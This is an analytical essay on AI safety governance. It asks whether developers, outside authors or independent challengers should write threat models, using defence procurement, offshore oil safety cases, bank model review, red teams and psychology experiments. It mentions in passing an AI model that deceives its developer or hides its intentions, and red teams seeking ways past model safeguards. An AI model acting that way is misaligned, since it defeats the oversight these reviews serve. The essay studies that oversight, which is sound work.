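The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes the process. A steering group of intelligence staff, testers and the programme office first identifies the system's critical parts and the relevant threats. An intelligence production centre then writes the report. For the largest programmes, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) validates it. For smaller ones, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, the military component concerned validates the report itself, and senior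 officials can waive it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.86, Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires programmes to use relevant information from the intelligence community in every phase and to plan for the threat expected at least ten years after the system first becomes operational. This makes it harder to limit the assumed threat to what the current design can handle. Programmes also have "critical intelligence parameters", levels of foreign capability that would compromise the system's mission. If an adversary passes one, the programme manager must convene a board to decide what to do.

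These rules appear to be current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists no newer version of the 2020 instruction. The department did, however, replace its wider process for setting military requirements in January 2026. Newer rules still give intelligence staff a role. The United States Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026), issued in April, requires the service's intelligence headquarters to certify that threat intelligence has informed each requirement, and to certify again before the acquisition strategy is approved.

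The Pentagon also checks its outside authors' work. *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a report from DOT&E, the office that oversees weapons testing, describes how DIA analysts working with the testers reviewed the VOLT for the missile defence system in the 2025 financial year. The analysts identified emerging threats and passed the testers' concerns to the intelligence centre's author. Department of the Air Force (2025) rules require analysts who see biased analysis to report it through their chain of command and an ombuds channel.

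The separation is less strict than it appears. The programme office sits on the steering group, so it helps to choose the threats from the start. At the office that handles the US Space Force's most urgent purchases, intelligence analysts take direction from programme managers, though the Space Force also expects them to track threats on their own initiative. Nuclear security regulators go further and set the threat themselves. Procurement rules only establish who does what, and they are not evidence that the resulting weapons cope better with real adversaries.

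Another reason for the Pentagon's arrangement, which has little to do with bias, is that intelligence agencies know things about foreign weapons that a programme office can't find out. With AI, the developer has much of the important knowledge, including what its unreleased models can do, how its staff use them and who can reach the weights. Nuclear weapons, where OpenAI relies partly on government officials, are an exception. For most other threats, an outsider working from scratch has less information than the planner at the start, and would struggle to list six scenarios in ten unless the developer gave them access.

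## The case for one team doing both

Supporters of joint authorship think an outsider's lack of information is a bigger problem than the builders' bias. They also argue that a team has to work out threats and defences together, that whoever creates a risk should have to show it is under control, and that passing a threat model back and forth wastes time and spreads secrets. These arguments are older than AI safety cases and come mainly from British industrial safety and software security, where joint authorship is normal.

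### What the builders know

In *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (2002), Peter Wilkinson, then an Australian offshore safety official, says that only the company that runs an oil platform can know it well enough to manage its safety. A regulator can't be on the platform all the time and doesn't have to keep it running. Wilkinson also wants workers to help with the safety case, because they know what happens in practice and why.

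Wilkinson gives the example of a 1970s platform that engineers had modified to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so a failure there would have had major consequences. The fix cost about £6 million. An outsider who didn't know the platform's history would have struggled to spot the problem. But knowing the platform wasn't enough, because the operator spotted the problem only when it had to write a safety case.

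In the invented example of the planner and the outsider, the planner listed an average of 1.2 of the three scenarios that the plan would not stop, and the outsider listed 1.8. But an outsider who knew enough to list only 30% of scenarios would find an average of 0.9 of those three, fewer than the biased planner. This outsider's list would still give a board deciding on release a fair estimate of coverage, but it would give an engineer deciding what to build next fewer gaps to fix.

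Outsiders can narrow the gap in knowledge by asking questions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's work, but they then spend part of their effort working out what the staff already know.

### Why threats and defences change each other

Mitigations create new scenarios. Suppose the company in the stolen-weights example later thinks of the dishonest employee and sends every request to copy the weights through one approval server. The server's administrator can now approve their own request. If the company requires two approvers, they might collude, or one might get tired and approve everything. Researchers who find the process too slow might keep a spare copy somewhere less secure. None of these scenarios would appear in a threat model finished before the server existed.

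Security engineers sometimes draw this as an attack–defence tree, a diagram in which countermeasures can branch off from attacks, and further attacks from countermeasures. In physical engineering, the threat can determine the dimensions of the defence. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that moved its living quarters to a separate structure, joined to the rest of the complex by a 70-metre bridge. The operator chose that length by predicting what would happen if a riser (a pipe that connects a platform to the seabed) failed.

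Software developers have made a routine of this back-and-forth. The consultant Adam Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions, which Shostack (2024) sets out in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A team building a tool that lets researchers download a model for testing might use them like this:

1. "What are we working on?" The developers draw the route that the weights take from storage, through a test server, to a researcher's laptop. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for developers on a blockchain network, recommends a diagram of this kind and has the development team record where the data is stored, who controls each part and where one part trusts another.
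2. "What can go wrong?" The developers follow the route and look for trouble at each step. It ends with a person holding a complete copy of the weights, so they are likely to think of a dishonest employee.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" They decide to keep the weights on the test server and let researchers run their tests remotely.
4. "Did we do a good job?" They check that every threat has a response and that the diagram is still accurate. It isn't, because remote access is a new way in, so they go back to the first question.

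The same developers answer all four questions because each answer depends on the others. They need the diagram to find the threats, and responding to the threats changes the diagram. In notes on the framework, Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" in the first question because "building" draws people towards a waterfall process, in which a team finishes one stage before starting the next. Equinor's *Getting Started*, a guide for software developers at the Norwegian energy company, recommends threat modelling "early and often".

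In software security, "threat modelling" usually includes choosing the mitigations. AI developers mostly use "threat model" for the answer to "What can go wrong?", the only one of the four questions without the word "we". An outsider could list the threats and give the list to the developers, as long as someone updated it whenever the design changed.

"Did we do a good job?" is the weakest step, since the people who did the job also grade it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for the field, uses the wording "Did we do a good *enough* job?" Shostack likes that this version reduces the pressure, but he misses the aspiration and keeps the original.

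### Robens, Piper Alpha and ownership of the argument

Britain reached joint authorship by a different route. In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, the government asked a committee under Lord Robens to review workplace safety. In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the committee counted nine groups of safety statutes, backed by nearly 500 sets of detailed rules, and decided there was too much law. It thought all these rules had led people to see safety as something outside agencies imposed on them. The committee placed the main responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Each firm was to assess its own problems methodically and act on what it found.

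The committee had some evidence that lists written by outsiders miss a lot. In 1966, factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents, only 50 (19 per cent) involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors blamed most of the accidents on working habits, untidy sites and human error, and didn't think more rules would have helped. This suggests that a firm could follow the official list carefully and still hurt a lot of people. It doesn't show that the rules covered only a fifth of the dangers, because the inspectors couldn't count accidents that the rules had prevented.

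The committee also worried about dividing the work within a firm. It was reluctant to make every larger firm appoint a safety officer, partly because doing so can lead everyone else to treat safety as less their concern. Engineers who receive their threat model from another department might similarly build exactly what it requires and stop looking for other threats.

Offshore oil operators had to write their own safety cases after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation.

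Cullen wanted to give operators more of the work even though the government's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (1990), reported that the operator's senior managers had been "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained". Government inspectors had also visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults serious enough for the authorities to prosecute the operator successfully, but their visits had not prevented the disaster. Barrell (1992), who ran the new offshore safety regulator, explains Cullen's reasoning in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Responsibility lies first with operators, Barrell writes, because only they can develop and put into effect a system that keeps their installations safe.

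The new regulations required an offshore operator to show in its safety case that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. In AI terms, the law required the same company to write both the threat model and the mitigations.

The law also gave operators a reason to take the work seriously. In *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) calls the arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions", because prosecutors could charge an operator that failed to follow the procedures in its own safety case. An operator could not easily avoid liability by leaving a hazard out, since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 also gave employers a general duty to keep people safe so far as was reasonably practicable, including in matters that no other rule covered. Without penalties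 like these, giving a company ownership of its safety case mostly means trusting the company.

Cullen also wanted operators' work checked. The regulator had to accept each safety case formally, and operators had to arrange audits by people independent of line management. Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, with a target of about 400 by 1994. This history is good evidence that serious people wanted operators to write the safety cases, but none of them thought that would be enough. Charles Haddon-Cave knew from the Nimrod inquiry how badly safety cases can fail, but he still wanted them "home-grown" (*Zen and Safety Cases*, 2017).

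The ownership argument applies less clearly to who should think of the threats. A company can take an outsider's list, add to it and remain fully answerable for the result. Robens and Cullen give reasons not to outsource the whole threat model, but few reasons to refuse a second one. Their setting was also different. Workers on an oil platform are the people most likely to die if the safety case is wrong, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't work for the developer.

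### New York's cyber defenders

In at least one field study, security staff modelled threats and then devised their own defences. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes a study at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees and had not used threat modelling before. The study ran from June to November 2017, and 25 people, 37 per cent of the staff, completed it. Most were technicians, but some were managers and administrative staff.

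Participants took a one-hour class on Center of Gravity, a method that comes from 19th-century military strategy. They practised by defending the Galactic Empire in *Star Wars* and then a made-up online shop. Each of them then applied the method to their own job in an individual session. They wrote down what their defences were meant to achieve, listed the assets that helped achieve it, and picked the one on which all the others depended. They worked out what that asset did, what it needed in order to do it, and how each of those needs could fail. They then listed who or what could take advantage, from foreign hackers to badly trained colleagues, and wrote a defence plan. These steps took an average of 37 minutes.

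The 25 plans contained 147 mitigations. Participants thought about a third of these were new, another third improved on existing defences, and the city already had the rest. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had put at least one of their own mitigations into practice, and 20 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work.

Cyber Command had adopted eight kinds of new control by the time the researchers returned at 120 days. They had data on three:

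| What staff recommended | What Cyber Command did | What happened within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Put 1,331 sensors on machines that had none | The sensors identified 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| Stronger logins | Required a second proof of identity, besides a password, for 80 accounts | The extra step stopped attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts |
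| Outside testing | Ran a 24-hour "bug bounty", inviting outside researchers to look for flaws | Seventeen researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server |

These are real improvements, and the staff made them quickly. But the researchers couldn't run a comparative experiment in a working security operation, so the study had no comparison group that used a threat model by separate authors and none that carried on as before. Outsiders with the same amount of time might have done better or worse.

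The data also can't show what the participants missed. Stevens and colleagues took their logs only from defences that the participants had recommended, so an attack that none of the 25 had imagined would probably not appear. Two senior leaders of Cyber Command assessed the plans and thought that 24 of the 25 would deal with the threats they named. The leaders were judging coverage of listed threats, which the stolen-weights company also had.

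Many of the mitigations were basic. The city followed federal, state and local security standards, yet had not turned on stronger logins for the accounts in question. This fits the complaint that general rules from outside miss particular gaps, but a competent outside consultant would surely have suggested stronger logins quickly. The web-server flaws don't clearly support either side. An employee thought of the bug bounty after realising that automated tools might miss complex problems, but outsiders found the flaws.

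The study supports the claim that defences need their own threat models. Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a security tool or something similar, such as a firewall or a server, as the asset everything depended on. Staff also worried that an attacker could corrupt updates to security tools before they arrived, and Cyber Command began to check each update. People who didn't run those tools would have had less reason to think of that risk.

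### The cost of a hand-off

Stevens and colleagues would have liked more judges, and more independent ones, but the city's need for confidentiality and the leaders' lack of time ruled this out. They also kept some details of the defences and weaknesses out of their paper to avoid helping attackers. AI developers have the same problem. A good threat model for weight theft would be useful to a thief, and everyone who reads it is another person the thief could trick or bribe.

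A hand-off also takes time. Suppose an outside author and a company need six exchanges before the threat model and the defences match, and each exchange takes two weeks to schedule, clear and answer. That is twelve weeks, roughly the shortest interval that Anthropic allows between its Risk Reports. A single team might finish six exchanges in a few days. The engineers may also change the design again while the outsider waits for an answer.

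Neither drawback seems decisive. The Pentagon shares far more sensitive material with the people who write its threat assessments, and Anthropic has already given METR's evaluators extensive access. An outsider who writes a single list from scratch needs only one exchange, at least until the system changes. The delay is much greater if the outsider is the only author, because the engineers then have to wait for a new threat model every time they change a defence.

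### Familiarity as a source of blind spots

The main objection to joint authorship is that people who know a system well stop noticing things about it. In 2018, Cullen told an oil industry conference that warning signs had frequently preceded major accidents. Energy Voice reported that people had done nothing about some of these signs because they treated them as commonplace or misread them as harmless. Someone new to a platform might ask about a recurring alarm that the crew have got used to.

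The New York results contain a hint of the same problem. The technicians mostly chose security tools as their most important asset, but four of the six people in support roles chose something less technical, such as relationships, funding or policies. Four participants realised that Cyber Command relied too heavily on personal relationships where it needed written agreements, so a change of staff could undo years of cooperation. A threat model written only by network engineers might well have left this out. A company can deal with part of the problem by asking a wider range of its own employees.

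Supporters of joint authorship reply that a structured method makes people consider things they would otherwise overlook. In New York, 12 of the 25 participants said they came to understand capabilities, needs or weaknesses they had never considered. One manager had not thought about how a major terrorist attack on the city could stop Cyber Command from doing its job. But the other 13 reported nothing new, and seven of them thought the method only rearranged familiar ideas about defence. Another technique is the pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why.

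A team that writes both the threat model and the mitigations can also borrow ideas from outsiders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* describes a manufacturer's security team that uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers have used, to decide which threats to its product matter most. The team then recommends mitigations itself. The two jobs are still partly separate, since other people compiled the catalogue. This approach should work well for thefts and break-ins, which have a long record, but it offers less help with threats that have little or no history, such as an AI model that deliberately deceives its developer.

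A better method can correct for an author's poor memory, but it doesn't change what the author stands to gain or lose. Participants in New York listed urgent priorities on a wall of their main meeting room, which helped them show senior leaders why the work mattered. Finding a new gap was good for them, but it might not be good for people at an AI company about to release a model.

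## The case for one author with an independent challenger

A company could have the same engineers write the threat model and design the mitigations, and bring in an independent challenger who is outside their reporting line and rewarded for finding gaps. The engineers would use everything they know and remain answerable for the result, while the challenger would follow Leveson's advice and try to prove the system unsafe. Cullen wanted something similar for offshore oil platforms.

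The invented planner with ten scenarios gives a rough idea of what a challenger might add. On average, the planner listed 1.2 of the three scenarios that the plan didn't stop. Suppose a challenger reads the list, looks only for gaps, and has an even chance of finding each missing one. The challenger would add 0.9 on average, for a total of 2.1, and reported coverage would fall from 84 to 75 per cent, closer to the true figure of 70. But someone who has just read the planner's list may start to think like the planner. If the chance of finding each missing gap is only one in five, the total is about 1.6 and reported coverage is still 80 per cent. The outsider who started from a blank page found 1.8. So a challenger could do better or worse than a second author, depending on how freely they can think after reading the first author's work.

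### How much distance engineers require

Engineers in older industries have written down how far a checker should stand from the author. IEC 61508 is a general international standard for the electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It requires an independent assessment, and the minimum distance grows with the harm that could result:

| Possible harm | Who must assess the work, at a minimum |
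|---|---|
| Minor injury | Another person |
| Permanent injury or one death | Another person or another department |
| Several deaths | Another department or another organisation |
| Very many deaths | Another organisation |

Where the table gives a choice, a new or complex design calls for the more independent assessor. These levels apply to the early stages of a project, including the hazard analysis. California's AI law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths, so most of the AI threat models in this debate would presumably belong in the bottom row. "Another organisation" is slightly less strict than it sounds, because a large company can use an internal body that has separate management and resources.

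ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has three main levels of independence for reviewers. At the lowest, the reviewer only has to be someone other than the author. At the middle level, the reviewer must also have a different direct manager. At the highest, the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over release. At OpenAI, a threat analyst and a safeguards engineer who both work for the Head of Preparedness could probably review each other's work at the lower levels but not the highest.

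For many documents, the reviewer's required level of independence rises with a rating of how dangerous a failure would be. But the reviewer of the hazard analysis always needs the highest level, even if the analysis finds little danger. This makes sense because the hazard analysis produces the danger rating. If the required independence depended on that rating, an author who underestimated a hazard would also get a less independent reviewer. Anthropic's rule on compulsory reviews has this weakness.

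Neither standard covers advanced AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers have no equivalent of ISO 26262 and must decide for themselves how much safety work is enough. The nearest proposal may be the four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which run from audits over a limited period to continuous verification. These levels grade how thorough and continuous the checking is, so a developer could move up the scale without choosing a more independent auditor.

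### Effective challenge in banking

US bank regulators describe what a good challenger can do in their guidance on the statistical models that banks use to make decisions. A bank's analysts might build a model that predicts how many borrowers will default, and a reviewer might notice that all their data come from years of rising house prices. Similarly, the reviewer of a threat model might notice that every thief it lists is a remote hacker.

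In 2011, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called this kind of criticism "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The company in the stolen-weights example could fail on any of the three. A colleague hoping for the same release bonus has the wrong incentives. An outsider who can't read the access records lacks the relevant competence, however clever they are, and a reviewer whose report nobody acts on has no influence.

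In April 2026, US regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough authority to get changes made. The regulators still warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, but they write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

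The change is some evidence against the view that the reviewer's place in the organization matters most, since the regulators say they drew on fifteen years of supervision. But they were also loosening the rules, so it would be rash to treat the change as a finding about independence. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

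The Federal Reserve also left generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out a framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI in general. The framework supplements existing practice and creates no new expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the framework allows for stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, the same principle as in IEC 61508.

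AI companies already have challengers with some of these qualities. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how much harm someone could do by retraining a model whose weights anyone can download. It gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its method, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests on an existing model. METR (2025) met with OpenAI's researchers and then submitted 17 recommendations. METR was clearly competent, and it was involved early enough for its advice to be useful. But it could only try to persuade OpenAI, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

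### Defeaters and counter-cases

A challenger who only says "I'm not convinced" is easy to ignore. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, records each objection in the safety case as a defeater, attached to the step it would undermine and kept on record with its answer. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, and a review of Google DeepMind's work has also used it.

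The weak step in the stolen-weights case is the claim that the four listed routes are the only realistic ones. A challenger attaches this defeater to that claim: "An employee with a valid login can copy the weights to a portable drive."

The company might try to refute the defeater by showing that no employee's account can read the whole file. It would need evidence, perhaps a test in which ordinary staff try to copy a dummy file and fail. The challenger could then attach a new defeater to the test because the test left out administrators.

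If the defeater holds, the company can change the system and revise the safety case, and the challenger can then look for defeaters in the new version. If the company instead leaves the system alone and adds the employee route to its total, the total exceeds the 1 per cent objective and the safety case fails.

Assurance 2.0 also offers ways to calculate how much one doubt matters. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the cyberattack argument, made up of seven components that all had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component. They calculated this both by multiplying the confidences (0.993⁷, or about 0.95) and by adding the doubts (7 × 0.7 per cent, or about 5 per cent). They suspect such high confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and a full safety case has many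 more than seven components.

By the same arithmetic, the stolen-weights company would gain more from checking that its list of routes is complete than from further testing of the routes already on it. Suppose it is 99.5 per cent confident that each of the four routes is closed, but only 90 per cent confident that the list is complete. If these judgements are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.995⁴ × 0.9, or about 88 per cent. More testing could raise the figure for each route to 99.9 per cent, but the total would still be just under 90 per cent. If the company instead did enough work on the list to be 99 per cent confident in it, the total would be about 97 per cent.

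The 90 per cent figure is the weak point, because somebody has to estimate it. Barrett and colleagues experimented with using language models instead of a panel of human experts, which makes such estimates easier to reproduce. The estimates could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text could make the same errors. Barrett and colleagues also suggest prioritising defeaters by how likely each one is to hold, how much it would damage the argument, and how much effort it would take to resolve. Considering effort is sensible, but it could give a busy company an excuse to leave the dishonest employee until last.

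Barrett and colleagues say that developers who assess their own systems have "inevitable blindspots." They want the search for defeaters to include internal and external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, and they particularly recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers." This is an expert recommendation, not a test of whether outsiders find more flaws.

A challenger can go further and write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Clymer and colleagues propose much the same thing, which they call a risk case. For the stolen weights, the main claim would be that the chance of theft exceeds 1 per cent a year. The challenger would support it by arguing that many employees can read the weights, that nothing stops them from copying the weights to a portable drive, and that dishonest staff are common enough to put the yearly risk near 3 per cent.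 The evidence might be the access list, a successful copy of a dummy file and records of insider thefts at similar companies.

A defeater only has to raise a doubt that the company must answer, but a counter-case has to be a complete argument, so the challenger needs more evidence and more access to write one. The challenger does not have to follow the company's structure, though, and can start from the harm, as a second threat-model author would. But the challenger could stop sooner. One route with a 3 per cent risk is enough to prove that the total is over 1 per cent, so a counter-case could end there. A threat-model author would have to keep looking for other routes, because the company needs to know about those too.

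### Red teams work inside somebody's scenario

The best-known challengers are red teams, which play the adversary while a blue team defends. The colours go back at least to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game that Prussian officers played in the early 19th century with red and blue pieces on a map. During the Cold War, American planners usually gave red to the Soviet side. AI developers use red teams similarly, to look for ways past a model's safeguards before release.

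*Kriegsspiel* also had an umpire, who described the situation to both sides, took their orders and decided what happened. Of the roles in the game, the umpire's most resembles writing a threat model. The red player could surprise blue by attacking from an unexpected direction, but only with the troops and map the umpire had provided.

Most red teams work under similar limits. The client decides which systems they may attack, by what means and for how long. With a broader brief, such as "get the weights out by any legal means", the testers at the company whose weights were stolen might well have thought of asking an employee to carry a drive out of the building.

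Even then, a red team has to carry out its attacks, and it can't realistically blackmail an engineer or wait three years for a recruit to be promoted. Somebody writing a threat model can easily include both. But a red team finds out whether an attack works, which is hard to do on paper, so a successful attack is better evidence than another entry on a list.

### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

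On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published a document on how it wants its own challengers to work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants assessors to have enough access to challenge its assumptions and "identify risks we may have missed". OpenAI had earlier said it used outsiders to protect against "self-confirmation", so it accepts at least part of the argument about bias.

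Under the document, assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, test its safeguards, check its tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and investigate serious incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. For the safety cases, they would ask whether the evidence supports the claims, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception. Those are good questions for a challenger, but there may be little to examine at first. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published six days after the document, described full safety cases as something the company was still building towards.

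Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the seven principles:

- a scope agreed in advance, with the safety claims on record
- access in proportion to the task, within limits that protect intellectual property
- a transparent method
- assessors with proven expertise and independence
- protection of confidential information
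- practical recommendations for fixing weaknesses
- responsible publication

Agreeing the scope first can make it harder to find missed risks. In the stolen-weights case, if the recorded claim is that four routes are closed, an assessor can confirm that and stop. If the claim is that the chance of theft is below 1 per cent, the assessor can also examine theft by employees. OpenAI does want each claim to come with its assumptions and limits, which would help an assessor who is allowed to question them.

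A compulsory audit can be ineffective if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which requires audits but appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave. The paper also warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public.

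Constantin also reports that labs would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, and could ask for redactions. A delay is reasonable when someone could still exploit the problem. Nobody should announce that employees can steal the weights before the company has had a chance to stop them. But the final report should still record that the original safety case missed this route, because the omission affects how far readers should trust the rest of the list. A request for redactions is weaker than a veto, and how much it matters depends on what happens when the assessor refuses. OpenAI has begun to try outside assessment, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations in November.

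### Assigned and sincere dissent

A formal challenger is assigned to disagree, and psychologists have some evidence that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with people who faced a devil's advocate assigned to argue the other side. Those who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate tested, which differed in what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

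That would be bad for a company that appoints a different colleague each quarter to attack its safety case, because the engineers might listen politely and end up more confident in the case than before.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on decision-making, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. This is more encouraging than Nemeth's results but compatible with them, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one.

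Schwenk also looked at dialectical inquiry, in which somebody prepares a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. The evidence that this beat the expert's recommendation was weaker. That gives only limited support for choosing a challenger over a second author, because someone writing a rival plan has to disagree with the first plan, while someone writing a second threat model doesn't have to disagree with anyone and may not have read the first.

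These experiments mostly concern how a critic affects other people's thinking. A challenger of a safety case can also bring facts. If a test shows that an employee can copy a dummy file to a drive, it doesn't matter whether the person who suggested the test was sincere. Sincerity probably matters more for threats that a quick test can't confirm or rule out, such as a model that hides its intentions. For those, a company would do better with people who already doubt its argument than with colleagues assigned a turn at doubting it. METR's staff are also assigned to the job in a sense, but many of them presumably chose it because they were worried.

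### Where the three positions part

Hardly anyone in this debate wants developers to stop thinking about threats, or wants nobody to check them. The disagreement comes down to four questions, and a person could reasonably change sides over any of them:

1. **Is the bias real and large?** If it is small, one team can do both jobs with an ordinary review. A large bias would favour a challenger or a separate author.
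2. **Does a second author find what the first one missed?** An outsider who starts from a blank page might produce mostly the same list, or a list of threats that insiders know to be impossible. In that case, a challenger who reads the company's work would be cheaper and probably better. If the new list contains serious threats that a challenger would also have missed, the second author is worth the cost.
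3. **Do outsiders stay independent?** Challengers and separate authors both need access that only the developer can give, and they may want to be invited back. If they gradually come to think like the company, much of the advantage over joint authorship disappears.
4. **Do their findings lead to action?** A dishonest employee on an outsider's list is as dangerous as one on nobody's list until the company changes who can copy the weights. If companies mostly act on threats that their own engineers identified, that favours joint authorship. If they ignore unwelcome findings from anyone without the power to stop a release, it matters less who writes the list than who holds that power.

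## Experiments on whether people overlook threats to their own plans

The invented planner listed nine in ten of the scenarios that the plan stopped, but only four in ten of those it didn't. To find the real figures, researchers would have to ask people to design a defence and list the threats to it, then compare their lists with those of people who had never seen the design. The best-known experiments use much simpler tasks, such as guessing a rule about numbers or working out why a car won't start, and each tests a small part of the argument about bias.

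### A car that won't start

In a 1978 experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice gaps in a list of things that could go wrong. They showed students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many out of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

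Other students saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. To account for the gap, the students needed to add the missing branches' share to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. The psychologists then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

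| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | "Other" in their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students recovered about a sixth of the missing share, the second just over a quarter, and the mechanics about two fifths. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, although the groups of mechanics were small. A later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* fits a milder reading, since people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though they still didn't allow fully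 for the missing branches.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. If a company's board reacts the same way, a short list of threats could make it underestimate both the total risk and the risk from unlisted threats.

The table compares people's estimates with other people's estimates, not with repair records. People who saw the full tree may have given too much weight to mischief because it was printed in front of them. Still, the groups differed only in the diagram they saw, and that changed their answers a lot.

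The experiment shows that people who read a list tend to underestimate what is missing from it. It doesn't show that authors overlook threats to their own plans, because none of the participants had drawn the tree. The finding applies to an outside reviewer as much as to the engineer who wrote the list. If anything, it is a reason to have a second author write a list without seeing the first, since a challenger usually reads the company's list before responding. But the participants only had to estimate a number for "other", and someone whose job is to name the missing causes might do better.

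Asking authors how complete their list is may not help much either. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. A different group did somewhat better after a 20-minute lecture on probability, but was still wrong about one time in six at odds of 50 to 1 or more. Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack argument needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components, so it would fail with errors of this size.

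Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it.

### Testing somebody else's theory

Experiments on how people test a theory are more relevant to the question of authorship. Many use a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter thinks of a rule that the numbers 2-4-6 fit. Participants propose other sets of three numbers, hear whether each one fits, and state the rule when they feel sure of it.

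The rule is "any ascending numbers", but a typical participant guesses "even numbers going up in twos" and tries 10-12-14, then 16-18-20. Both get a yes, so the guess looks right. Only 21 per cent of Wason's participants got the rule right at their first announcement.

The guess is too narrow, so no set that fits it can expose the mistake. The participant has to try a set like 5-10-15, which breaks the guess but might still obey the rule. The stolen-weights company was in much the same position. Its four routes were all real, but they were only part of the danger, and testing them would never have revealed the employee with a portable drive. If the list had instead been too broad and included a route that no attacker could use, testing that route could have exposed the error.

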